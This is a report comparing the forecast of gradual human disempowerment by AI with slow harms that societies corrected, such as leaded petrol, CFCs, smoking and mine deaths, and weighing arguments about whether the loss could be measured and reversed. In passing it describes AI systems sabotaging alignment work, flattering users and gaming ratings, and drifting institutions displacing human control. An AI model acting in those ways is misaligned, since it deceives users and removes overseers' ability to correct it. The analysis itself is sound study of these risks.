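# AI-driven disempowerment compared with slow harms that societies corrected

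## What is being compared

Gradual disempowerment is the forecast that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI systems come to do work and make decisions that used to need people. Some who think this could begin also expect society to notice and correct it. They can point to slow harms that societies brought under control, such as leaded petrol, ozone-destroying chemicals, smoking and deaths at work. These harms built up over years or decades, and no single event forced a response.

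The comparison is between slow harms that societies have corrected and a predicted loss of human influence to AI. The earlier cases are reassuring to the extent that the conditions that made correction possible would also hold for this loss.

### Gradual disempowerment

The concept comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, who set it against the more familiar scenario in which AI systems seize control abruptly. Their argument has six steps:

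1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, produce roughly what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep these systems in line: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
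4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Drift in one system worsens drift in the others. Firms can turn economic power into favourable law, for example, and favourable law into more economic power.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and in the extreme they may struggle to stay alive.

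The argument depends largely on the reliance described in the second step. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. People therefore steer the economy mostly without meaning to, by working and spending what they earn. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it.

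Gradual disempowerment differs from power concentration, in which most people lose influence to a few other people. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence to AI systems or to institutions that no longer need people. The two can overlap. *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a path on which some companies and politicians first gain power by adopting AI, and later find that they cannot overrule it without losing to their competitors.

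Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people keep or gain wealth in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. The economy grows, and people may live well on investments or state payments, but AI systems make a growing share of the decisions about what the economy is for. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who now produce more elaborate art and share it more widely than before, but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even though the economy appears rich.

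Relative disempowerment is an unusual harm because, unlike with lead in a child's blood, people could disagree about whether it is harmful at all. 80,000 Hours notes that some worlds run by AI might look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent management. It sees the danger in a handover that is unintentional and that few people would endorse. Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss real even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chooses.

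All of this is a forecast, since nobody has observed a society in which AI has taken over the functions that the six steps describe. Kulveit and colleagues write of what "could" and "might" happen, and 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. The nearest observations concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in people's real use of AI language models, and its link to the larger scenario is conditional: if teams of people and AI produce work that departs from human values and outcompete people working alone, economically and culturally important work could drift as the forecast describes.

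A critic might say that the forecast leaves out how societies correct harms, which is the subject of this comparison. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this type contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although conflict and organised resistance have redirected technologies before. The objection has force, but Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer "not necessarily", because companies that gain from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence the policy and public opinion that might restrain them. They add that the process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction".

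*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A society that had lost influence but could still regain it would meet only the first condition, and the history of corrected harms is relevant to the second.

### Four harms that societies corrected

*Lead in petrol.* Fuel companies added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. The exhaust spread lead through air and soil and into children's blood, where it damages the developing brain. Governments phased out leaded petrol country by country, while refiners turned to other ways of raising octane. Carmakers also fitted catalytic converters, which leaded fuel ruins.

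*Ozone-destroying chemicals.* Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, rose into the stratosphere and broke down the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to phase out CFC production, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

Smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and other illnesses, mostly decades after a person starts. Taxes, advertising bans, health warnings and smoke-free laws have cut smoking sharply in many countries, though tobacco still kills millions of people a year.

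*Deaths at work.* Early industrial mines, railways and factories killed large numbers of workers through explosions, roof falls and unguarded machines. Safety laws, inspection, trade unions and schemes that made employers pay for injuries lowered death rates in industrial countries. A shift of jobs away from the most dangerous trades also helped.

Of the four harms, governments nearly ended two, the use of lead in road fuel and of CFCs, and only reduced the other two, smoking and deaths at work. Deaths at work are a "slow harm" only in a loose sense, because a mine explosion is sudden, though the toll across thousands of workplaces built up slowly. In all four cases, the damage continued during a long correction lag, the time from the first good evidence to effective action.

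### Correction as a chain

The pattern shared by the four cases can be described as a chain of six links. Each link has an enabler, a feature of the harm or its setting that made that link easier to establish.

| Link in the chain | Enabler | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers measure the harm | Measurable outcomes | Lead levels in children's blood |
| The public sees who suffers | Identifiable victims | Miners killed underground |
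| Researchers name the cause | Clear causation | Smoking and lung cancer |
| Someone finds an alternative | Available substitutes | Refrigerants that spare the ozone layer |
| Reformers overcome the opponents | Unconcentrated opposition | American CFC producers who came round to the ozone treaty |
| Those harmed make the state act | Victims who keep political voice | Workers who could vote and strike |

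In this report, a substitute is any other way of getting the benefit of a product or practice with less of the harm, such as a new chemical or a guard on a machine. Voice means the recognised ways of demanding change, such as voting, protest, lawsuits and petitions. Leverage means the work, taxes, military service or business as customers that people can withhold from others who need it, and a strike uses both voice and leverage.

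The links can come in a different order from the table, and one missing link can hold up the chain even when the others are in place. In the ozone case, chemists published the mechanism eleven years before anyone confirmed the hole over Antarctica, so the explanation of the cause came before the measurement. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, regulators largely neglected the theory until that evidence arrived as an accidental by-product of an experiment with another purpose.

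### Where the six enablers come from

The enablers draw on two bodies of work about policy. One is *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a set of studies of American regulatory programmes edited by the political scientist James Q. Wilson. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of the book, explains that Wilson sorted regulation by who pays for it and who benefits. He called the result entrepreneurial politics when a few pay and many benefit, client politics when many pay and a few benefit, interest-group politics when the costs and benefits both fall on narrow groups, and majoritarian politics when both spread widely.

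Rules against lead, CFCs and cigarettes are mostly examples of entrepreneurial politics, because a few producers stood to lose a lot while each member of the public stood to gain only modestly. Workplace safety looks more like a contest between two interest groups, employers and workers. A harm is easier to correct when the opposition is spread out, but these four were corrected despite mostly concentrated opposition.

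*Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (Melnick, 1998) describes how reformers managed this. American environmental groups could not organise everyone who breathed dirty air, but they could threaten to rouse them. For example, they published a list of the legislators with the worst environmental records, "The Dirty Dozen", so that inattentive voters knew whom to blame. The threat worked because legislators feared losing votes, so it depended on political voice, one of the enablers. It also shows that the enablers depend on one another, since voice made up for the concentration of the opposition.

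The other source is the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, whose first volume appeared in 2001. It collected case studies of hazards including asbestos, CFCs, "mad cow" disease and overfishing. For each one the contributors asked when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it, what that cost or saved, and what others could learn. Several of the twelve lessons in the summing-up chapter correspond to enablers:

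- long-term monitoring and research into early warnings (measurable outcomes);
- a search for alternative ways of meeting the same need (available substitutes);
- regulators who stay independent of interested parties (the problem of opposition);
- action on "reasonable grounds for concern" without waiting for final proof (clear causation, or rather how to manage without it).

Identifiable victims have the weakest sourcing of the six. The agency recommends drawing on the knowledge of workers and local residents, who are often the people most exposed, but it treats them more as sources of information than as people whose stories move the public. The idea comes more from psychological research on how people respond to a named person compared with a statistic.

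No study appears to have tested the six enablers as a set. The closest is Walt and Gilson's review, *Can frameworks inform knowledge about health policy processes?*, which tested published papers on how health problems reach the political agenda against an existing framework by Shiffman and Smith. Some factors in that framework resemble the enablers, including credible indicators, effective interventions and the mobilisation of civil society. But the framework deals with why a problem wins priority, not whether the harm stops. The six are best treated as a working checklist that has no agreed weights and may be incomplete. It leaves out luck and timing, though Melnick gives luck a share in every major American environmental law. Wilson himself distrusted single explanations of regulatory politics, which he compared to a single explanation of disease.

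DeLong also relays a doubt from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asks what happens to Wilson's scheme when nobody knows how costs and benefits will be distributed. The distribution became clear in time for lead and cigarettes, but it may stay unclear for much longer with AI, since the same person can gain from cheap AI services as a customer and lose influence as a worker and a citizen.

### What an argument from analogy needs

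The hopeful case is an argument from analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the standard form: one thing resembles another in known respects and has some further feature, so the other has that feature too, or something like it. Here the first thing is the group of corrected harms, the second is gradual disempowerment, and the further feature is that society put the harm right. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and some arguments of this form support it very weakly. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, as the Earth does, and concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they held life.

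Reid's similarities were real, but he had not shown that they had much to do with why the Earth supports life. The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished likenesses between two cases, which she called horizontal relations, from connections among features within a single case, which she called vertical relations. Her principle, the starting point of the dissertation *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*, is that causal relations must connect the known similarities to the predicted one, so the shared features have to be the ones that produced the outcome.

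The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from English law. In 1932 the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail inside it. The maker could foresee the danger of carelessness, and the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its faults. Although his case had much in common with the ginger beer case, it lacked one of the features that had created the liability.

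The most obvious similarity between gradual disempowerment and the corrected harms is that both are slow. This similarity, like any other, supports the hopeful conclusion only to the extent that it helped bring about correction, for instance by giving researchers time to measure the harm and reformers time to organise. The six enablers are proposed causes of correction, so a difference between the cases matters most when it involves one of them.

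An enabler may be necessary for correction, or its absence may only make correction slower, costlier or less complete. Counting how many of the six enablers AI disempowerment has would therefore be misleading, because five helpful enablers cannot make up for the lack of a necessary one.

If a society corrected a harm without a particular enabler, that enabler was not necessary. Smoking fell although a rich and concentrated industry fought for decades to protect it, so unconcentrated opposition helps but is not necessary. The same is true of identifiable victims, because governments acted on CFCs when most of the expected victims were unknown people who might develop skin cancer years later. The four cases cannot prove that any enabler is necessary, because all four ended in correction, and a feature they share might be just as common in harms that nobody corrected. In the Canadian cod fishery,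 by contrast, foreknowledge alone did not lead to correction. According to the European Environment Agency, the costs and benefits of early action were known before the stock collapsed, but the authorities took only limited measures because the uncertainties were large and action was expensive.

Political voice is harder to classify. Children with lead in their blood could not vote, but adults with votes, lawyers and medical training acted for them. So the victims themselves do not need the power to make a state act. If correction requires any form of political voice, it probably requires only that someone with influence over the state take the victims' side.

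## The argument that slowness allows correction

Sceptics of gradual disempowerment rely heavily on its slowness. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People would lose influence to AI slowly, over years or decades.
2. People come to understand a slow harm better as it unfolds.
3. People who understand a harm act against it.
4. Society can therefore deal with the loss of influence as it appears.

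The conclusion follows only if people act while they can still undo the loss. Most sceptics argue for one or two of the premises and take the rest for granted.

### Davidson's case for waiting

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most direct case for leaving the problem until later. He compares it with two faster dangers, AI systems seizing power and a small group using AI to stage a coup. By the time either became obvious, it might be too late to respond, and whoever was behind it would fight the response. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to plan it, and Davidson expects people to understand it much better once it has begun and to respond far more effectively than they could today. He describes his notes as very rough, based on a couple of days spent on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

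Davidson also expects AI to help correct the problem. An AI system is aligned when it reliably does what its developers or users want. He thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a threat when AI systems are aligned well enough not to seize power but still neglect people's interests. He doubts that this middle state would last, because companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment for years while the disempowerment unfolded. If those systems were already fairly well aligned, each improvement would make the next one easier. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, but then the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He allows that a system might fall between the two, doing whatever earns high ratings without either helping with alignment or hiding anything.

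Davidson's other main claim is that the process would leave some people in power. He goes through the economy, culture and the state, and Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, answers him on each.

Davidson accepts that people might stop earning wages. But he argues that some would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them, and that governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. Wealth would become very concentrated, but humans would still own it. Kulveit replied that the state has to enforce both property and taxation, so people would depend on it more than they do now. Davidson asked why, since all property already depends on the state. Another participant answered on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

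Davidson argues that people with money would decide what culture sells, even if AI systems produced nearly all of it. Those who fell for manipulative content would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. Kulveit thinks this treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes what the audience wants. He points out that people who earn very little from running anonymous social media accounts already influence the opinions of vastly richer people.

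Davidson finds it hardest to see how the people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power, because there would be few of them and truthful AI advisers could warn them. Kulveit doubts that such people have that much control even now. He says the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them, and he assumes that an institution's AI systems would serve the institution too. His example is the British monarchy. The tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, although monarchs long ago lost any real say over it.

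Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those who refused. On this reading, the example fits a violent takeover better than a gradual one. But it is also awkward for the sceptics, because the Stuart kings understood that Parliament was taking their power and lost it even though they fought to keep it.

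Davidson guesses that, in a world that has solved alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This guess weakens his case for waiting. He argues that if everyone were losing the means to live, everyone would have an enormous incentive to fix the problem. But under extreme power concentration, which he considers more likely, a few people gain, and they would be best placed to block a correction.

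Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, so companies stop offering ones that give unwelcome warnings. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are already doing, such as the belief that AI systems deserve their own resources. The people who object use AI less, and their share of wealth shrinks. Governments cannot agree to stop, because no bloc can check another's AI without seeing training data and code that the other wants to keep secret. Davidson still thinks changes on this scale are unlikely, partly because radical cultural change often comes when an older generation dies off, which he does not expect to happen here.

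In that scenario the harm is slow, but people do not come to understand it better because they depend on AI systems to learn about the world. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises a similar doubt about the present. If a society's shared grasp of the facts has already weakened, it may be unable to recognise the problem or coordinate a response. Time helps people understand a harm only if they have reliable ways to learn about it.

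### Whether informed people could vote to change course

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the online discussion of the paper that understanding the problem would lead people to act. He assumes developers can build AI systems that faithfully serve a particular person. People would then ask these systems where a proposed way of running a company or government would lead. If the answer was that people would lose all their power, they would choose something else. Shareholders, board members and citizens would keep formal control, and if things were heading for disaster, "people can vote to change them in almost all cases". If a few organisations got out of control anyway, everyone else could use the courts against them.

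Greenblatt thinks this argument requires only self-interest, not cooperation, because board members and politicians want to keep their own positions. He concedes that, in principle, everyone could chase power in ways that left everyone with almost none, but he sees no plausible account of how that would happen.

Kulveit replied that Greenblatt credits individuals with more control than they have even today. He argued that chief executives and prime ministers pursue some aims of their own, but also do what helps their institution survive and grow, often without noticing. Kulveit also asked who the "we" consulting the AI would be. He imagined an AI adviser, monitored by government systems, that tells a citizen the country is on course for disempowerment and needs massive reform. The adviser then says it cannot help destabilise the government because that would be illegal, and offers mental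 health advice instead.

Another defender of the paper answered with a simple model of competition. Two teams of people and AI systems compete for power, and only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction, on the condition that its human members stay in charge. The defender predicts that the first team will win, but that its people will no longer be running it. This result assumes that keeping people in charge puts a team at a disadvantage and that the losing team disappears. If the disadvantage were small, or if governments restrained the competition, the more careful team could survive.

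Greenblatt's position is also less comforting than it sounds, because he is asking whether the problem is "existential". A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* cites him and the researcher Fabien Roger for the view that gradual disempowerment is a problem but not an existential threat by itself. The commenter admits this is true only in a technical sense. By the same standard, humanity's potential would survive if one billionaire took over the Earth and killed almost everyone who disagreed with him, as long as the AI systems still took his orders. A human would still have power, but everyone else's votes would have no effect.

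### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the effects of AI will come slowly. They see AI as a powerful tool that people can control, like electricity or the internet. They distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, adoption by individual people and firms, and diffusion through society, which may also require new laws and new ways of organising work. In their account, each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not produce a sudden change outside it.

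The argument's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little to raise measured productivity. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was relying on the doctors' own diagnoses.

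In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. In slides on the essay, Narayanan gives the timescale for transformative effects as "Over decades". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor say they expect these effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They think the stages between the laboratory and society give people "many points of leverage".

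Unlike Davidson, who concludes that the work can wait, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting before a harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Their proposals include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. Their *Guide* says that the original essay should have made clearer that this approach also suits diffuse risks. It also says that AI's effects are hard to foresee. Attachment to AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. They regard the social effects of AI over the next three to five years as "anyone's guess".

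Narayanan and Kapoor also use history to answer the worry about competition. Competing companies in mining, meatpacking, steamboats and aviation once cut corners on safety because others bore the cost, and they stopped when regulation made them bear it themselves. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators were slow to act on social media, and that it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a faulty vehicle. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. A gradual loss of human influence looks closer to social media, since there would be no crash to investigate.

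Their optimism about control also rests on the prediction that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and overseeing it. If so, AI would not replace human participation in the way that gradual disempowerment requires. They take the systemic risks of inequality, concentrated power and democratic decline seriously, but think these are unlikely to be existential. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

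*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, accepts much of the evidence on diffusion but denies that it settles the matter, because slow adoption reveals more about institutions than about what they are adopting. The reply suggests social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years, as better comparisons than electricity. It also doubts that oversight will stay valuable, citing chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he maintained for years that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, according to the reply, the human partner had become useless. Chess is a weak guide to running a company because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, but it shows that people can become unnecessary to a task they were once confident of supervising.

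### How long correction took

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the change will take decades, that may not be long enough for correction. The table gives approximate dates for the four corrected harms. It uses American dates for lead and smoking, and British coal mines to represent deaths at work.

| Harm | First good evidence | First serious rule | Large fall in the harm | Years from evidence to large fall |
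|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol | 1965: a study finds Americans carrying far more lead than is natural | 1973: US government orders a phase-down | About 1990: average blood lead down by more than three quarters since the late 1970s | 25 |
| CFCs | 1974: chemists explain how CFCs could destroy ozone | 1978: US bans most CFC spray cans | 1996: rich countries end nearly all production | 22 |
| Smoking | 1950: British and American studies link smoking to lung cancer | 1970: US bans cigarette advertising on radio and television | About 1990: a quarter of US adults smoke, down from 42% in 1965 | 40 |
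| Deaths in coal mines | 1835: a parliamentary committee reports on mine accidents | 1850: a British law creates government mine inspectors | About 1900: death rate roughly a third of its 1850s level | 65 |

Several of these dates are matters of judgement. For lead, the count could start in 1925, when doctors at a US government conference warned against spreading it through city air. The gap between evidence and the first serious rule would then be 48 years instead of eight. For CFCs, the table records the fall in production, but the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists do not expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world until about 2040. On the dates given, a serious rule came four to 20 years after good evidence, and a large fall came 22 to 65 years after it.

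AI capabilities change much faster than that. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete with 50% success, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimated that the length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR has since lowered some recent values by up to 20%, and later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic are closer to four months. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index. Its data from September 2026 show the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Roughly 40 points separate GPT-4 from the best system of September 2026.

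Firms are adopting AI much more slowly than its capabilities are growing. On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. If the length of task that AI can handle, as measured by METR, doubles every four months, it quadruples in eight months, while the share of firms using AI grows by about a fifth.

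Adoption is the more relevant of the two for gradual disempowerment, because people lose influence only when someone uses AI in their place. In that respect the Census figures support the sceptics. But adoption can be slower than AI research and still be faster than lawmaking. If the share of firms using AI kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would pass 50% in less than five years. Of the four harms in the table, only CFCs went from good evidence to a serious rule more quickly than that, and none came close to a large fall in that time.

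The share of firms using AI also doesn't measure how much each firm uses it. A firm that adopted a chatbot in 2024 and hands over whole projects to AI in 2026 counts as one user in both years. Adoption is also uneven. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that about 90% of Claude Code, an AI programming tool made by Anthropic, was written by Claude Code itself. AI could be rapidly replacing human work in the few firms that build it, even if the average across all firms is low.

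The causes of the earlier harms also stayed the same while researchers studied them. The lead compound in petrol was the same in 1973 as in 1925, so old evidence about it stayed valid. The makers of an AI system may replace it before the results of a study of its effects appear.

Lawmakers have the advantage of starting earlier on AI than their predecessors did on lead and tobacco, which were already widely used before the first serious rules. Narayanan and Kapoor count about 700 AI-related bills in US state legislatures in 2024, dozens of which became law, and the European Union already has an AI Act with strict requirements for high-risk uses. However, a law can make an AI hiring tool fairer and safer without affecting how much of the economy people still run.

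### Understanding without action

Climate change is a clear counterexample to the premise that people act on a harm once they understand it. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958. An international panel has reviewed the evidence for governments since 1988, and it regards human influence on the climate as beyond doubt. Yet yearly global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. In the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one commenter cited climate change as an example of politicians failing to act on an obvious danger, and another replied that the panel's findings on the current path were less gloomy than this implied. Both have a point, because emissions have fallen in many rich countries and the worst projections look less likely than they once did, but the correction so far has been partial and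 decades late.

Smoking fell despite the tobacco industry's long fight. This is a counterexample to the opposite view, that understanding a harm achieves nothing against powerful opponents. The decline also fits Jedlička's point about organised resistance.

Smoking and burning fossil fuels differ in how much a person gains by stopping alone. A smoker who believes the evidence can quit and will probably live longer, whatever other smokers do. Doctors were among the first to read the studies and among the first to quit. Someone who stops burning fossil fuels bears the full burden but receives almost none of the benefit, so understanding the harm leads to little action unless governments make everyone act together.

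Much of the dispute over gradual disempowerment is about whether it is more like smoking or climate change. Greenblatt's argument implies that it is like smoking, because anyone who sees that they are about to lose power has a selfish reason to hold on to it and need not wait for others to act. The model of the two competing teams implies that it is like climate change, because a team that keeps people in charge puts itself at a disadvantage and may lose to one that does not. For most people, the climate comparison seems closer. A company that refuses to replace its staff with cheaper AI may lose customers to a competitor that replaces its own, and employees usually have no say in the decision. Greenblatt's reasoning applies best to people who already hold a lot of power, which again suggests that power would become concentrated.

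A list of corrected harms also makes correction look more likely than it is. Suppose that societies faced 20 slow harms and corrected five. A list of only those five would show success every time, although the true rate was one in four. Lead, CFCs, smoking and deaths at work give a similarly biased picture, since people cite them because societies brought them under control. The table of dates also understates delays, because it leaves out harms that are still uncorrected, such as climate change, and those have the longest delays. Harms that nobody has noticed yet appear on no list, and a gradual loss of influence could easily be one of them. The European Environment Agency's collection of late lessons has the opposite bias, because its editors were looking for warnings that went unheeded. An unbiased estimate of the odds of correction would have to start from harms identified when the first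 warnings came, before anyone knew how they would end.

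## Whether the harm can be measured

Measuring a harm is the first step towards correcting it. Regulators were considering loosening the limits on lead in petrol when they received the results of a national survey of lead in people's blood, which helped persuade them to tighten the limits instead.

### Blood lead and the limits on leaded petrol

Between 1976 and 1980 the US government ran the Second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, part of which measured people's exposure to toxic substances. Survey staff randomly selected areas of the country, then households within them, using a method designed to represent the whole population. They took blood samples and recorded the lead in micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre). Pirkle, Brody and colleagues (1994), who compared the survey with a later one, counted 9,832 people with lead measurements.

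*Blood-Lead Levels in U.S. Population*, an early report from the Centers for Disease Control, found that the average blood lead level fell 36.7% over the four years, from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms. The full analysis, which Annest and colleagues published in 1983, found a fall of 5.4 micrograms. Over roughly the same period, refiners cut the lead they added to petrol from 105,000 tons every six months to 50,000, according to a federal appeals court in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983).

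The survey teams moved from place to place, so average blood lead could have fallen because they tested different kinds of people in later years. Vernon Houk, a senior CDC official, ruled out differences in age, sex, race, income and region as the cause, along with chance and laboratory error. Other studies found that blood lead peaked each summer, when people drove more and refiners used more lead. Lead from paint and food stayed roughly constant through the year.

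In February 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked for comments on whether to relax its limit of half a gram of lead per gallon. All 60 independent health professionals who replied opposed the idea, and in August the agency proposed a stricter limit. The old limit was an average across all the petrol a refiner made, so as drivers switched to unleaded, refiners could have put more lead into each leaded gallon and still complied. The new limit of 1.10 grams per gallon applied only to leaded petrol. EPA expected it to cut lead use in 1990 by 58% compared with the old rule.

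A group of small refiners sued. The appeals court found that blood lead had fallen "in virtual lockstep" with petrol lead, and it upheld the new limit. The judges thought the evidence would have justified banning lead from petrol entirely. The survey had helped to settle whether to cut lead further, but it had not settled what the limit should be, and the judges criticised EPA for failing to explain, on health grounds, why it had chosen 1.10 grams over any other figure. They accepted the figure because refiners could meet it and because a single limit was fairer and more efficient.

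The survey was so useful partly because it measured lead in micrograms, a unit that is the same everywhere, so researchers could compare places and years. They also had the 1976 average as a baseline, and later work supplied a more natural one. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites an estimate of 0.016 micrograms for people before industrialisation, about a thousandth of the 1976 level.

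Researchers also knew the direction of harm, and nobody argued that children would be better off with more lead. They did disagree about how much a child could safely carry. The recognised danger level was 30 micrograms, while newer studies linked levels of 10 to 15 to lower intelligence. Finally, the survey was independent, because the government ran it and the companies selling lead and petrol had no control over the results.

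### Measures proposed for disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking disempowerment separately in the economy, culture and politics. The table compares four of their measures with blood lead.

| Measure | Unit | Baseline | Direction of harm | Independent collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in blood | Micrograms per decilitre | 1976 average and natural level | More is worse | Government survey |
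| Labour's share of output | Percentage of output | Near 60% in the US for over a century | Unclear | Government statistics |
| AI's share of output | Percentage, with no agreed way to divide joint work | None | Unclear | None yet |
| Share of decisions made by AI | None agreed | None | Unclear | Mostly company records |
| Complexity of law | Length or number of cross-references | Decades of published law | Unclear | Anyone can count |

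Labour's share of output is the easiest to measure, because government statisticians already calculate it. AI's share is harder to calculate, because there is no agreed method for dividing the fee when, for example, a lawyer and an AI system draft a contract together. AI's share could also fall as AI takes on more work, since competition might make AI services so cheap that they account for little of people's spending.

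To measure the share of decisions that AI makes, researchers would have to define what counts as a decision. A bank's AI system might approve 10,000 loans while the bank's directors decide to close one branch, but the closure could matter more. Researchers would also need to choose how to count decisions by a manager who signs whatever the AI recommends.

Legal complexity is meant as a proxy for whether people can still understand the laws they live under. However, law was becoming more complicated long before modern AI, and an AI system that explains the tax code might leave citizens better informed.

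The column on the direction of harm is the most troubling, because many proposed measures do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, raises this problem. Programmers who have AI write all their code, for example, may have lost control of their work or gained the ability to build far more. One reader compares empowering technology to a musical instrument, which lets a person compose things they could never sing. The post suggests interviewing people who use AI in a given field to help interpret the figures on how many people in that field use it.

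Other researchers have tried to define power formally. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats it as a person's capability to attain a wide variety of goals. But the paper does not investigate people's capability to influence one another, which is how voting and striking work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence), but only as shorthand, because placing a society on it requires a judgement about which forms of influence matter.

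*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, finds no widely accepted measures of this erosion and proposes three. They are based on decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member to settle the decision. The three measures are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

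For example, if a board of five decides by majority, any three members are just enough to win a vote, and there are ten such sets of three. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten sets is made up entirely of people. If they take three seats, none is, and the AI systems can outvote the people.

This method suits bodies that vote, but it can mislead where formal power differs from real power. Kulveit's example of someone in charge only in name is the British monarch, who on paper belongs to every decisive coalition in lawmaking because bills need royal assent. A human chief executive who always follows an AI system's advice would look just as important under this method. Moon and Boudreaux do allow for one hidden form of control, in which AI systems choose the options that reach human decision-makers.

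In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, said that his co-author Deger Turan was working with others on a single measure, the Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud thinks the index is very hard to build, because its makers must define what it means for a group to want something and work out what would have happened under other conditions. Turan runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, which lists indexes on the spread of AI, readiness for highly capable AI and threats to American democracy, but none on disempowerment. A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers indicators of AI's role in important social functions, but AI's influence could grow without people losing an equal amount of theirs.

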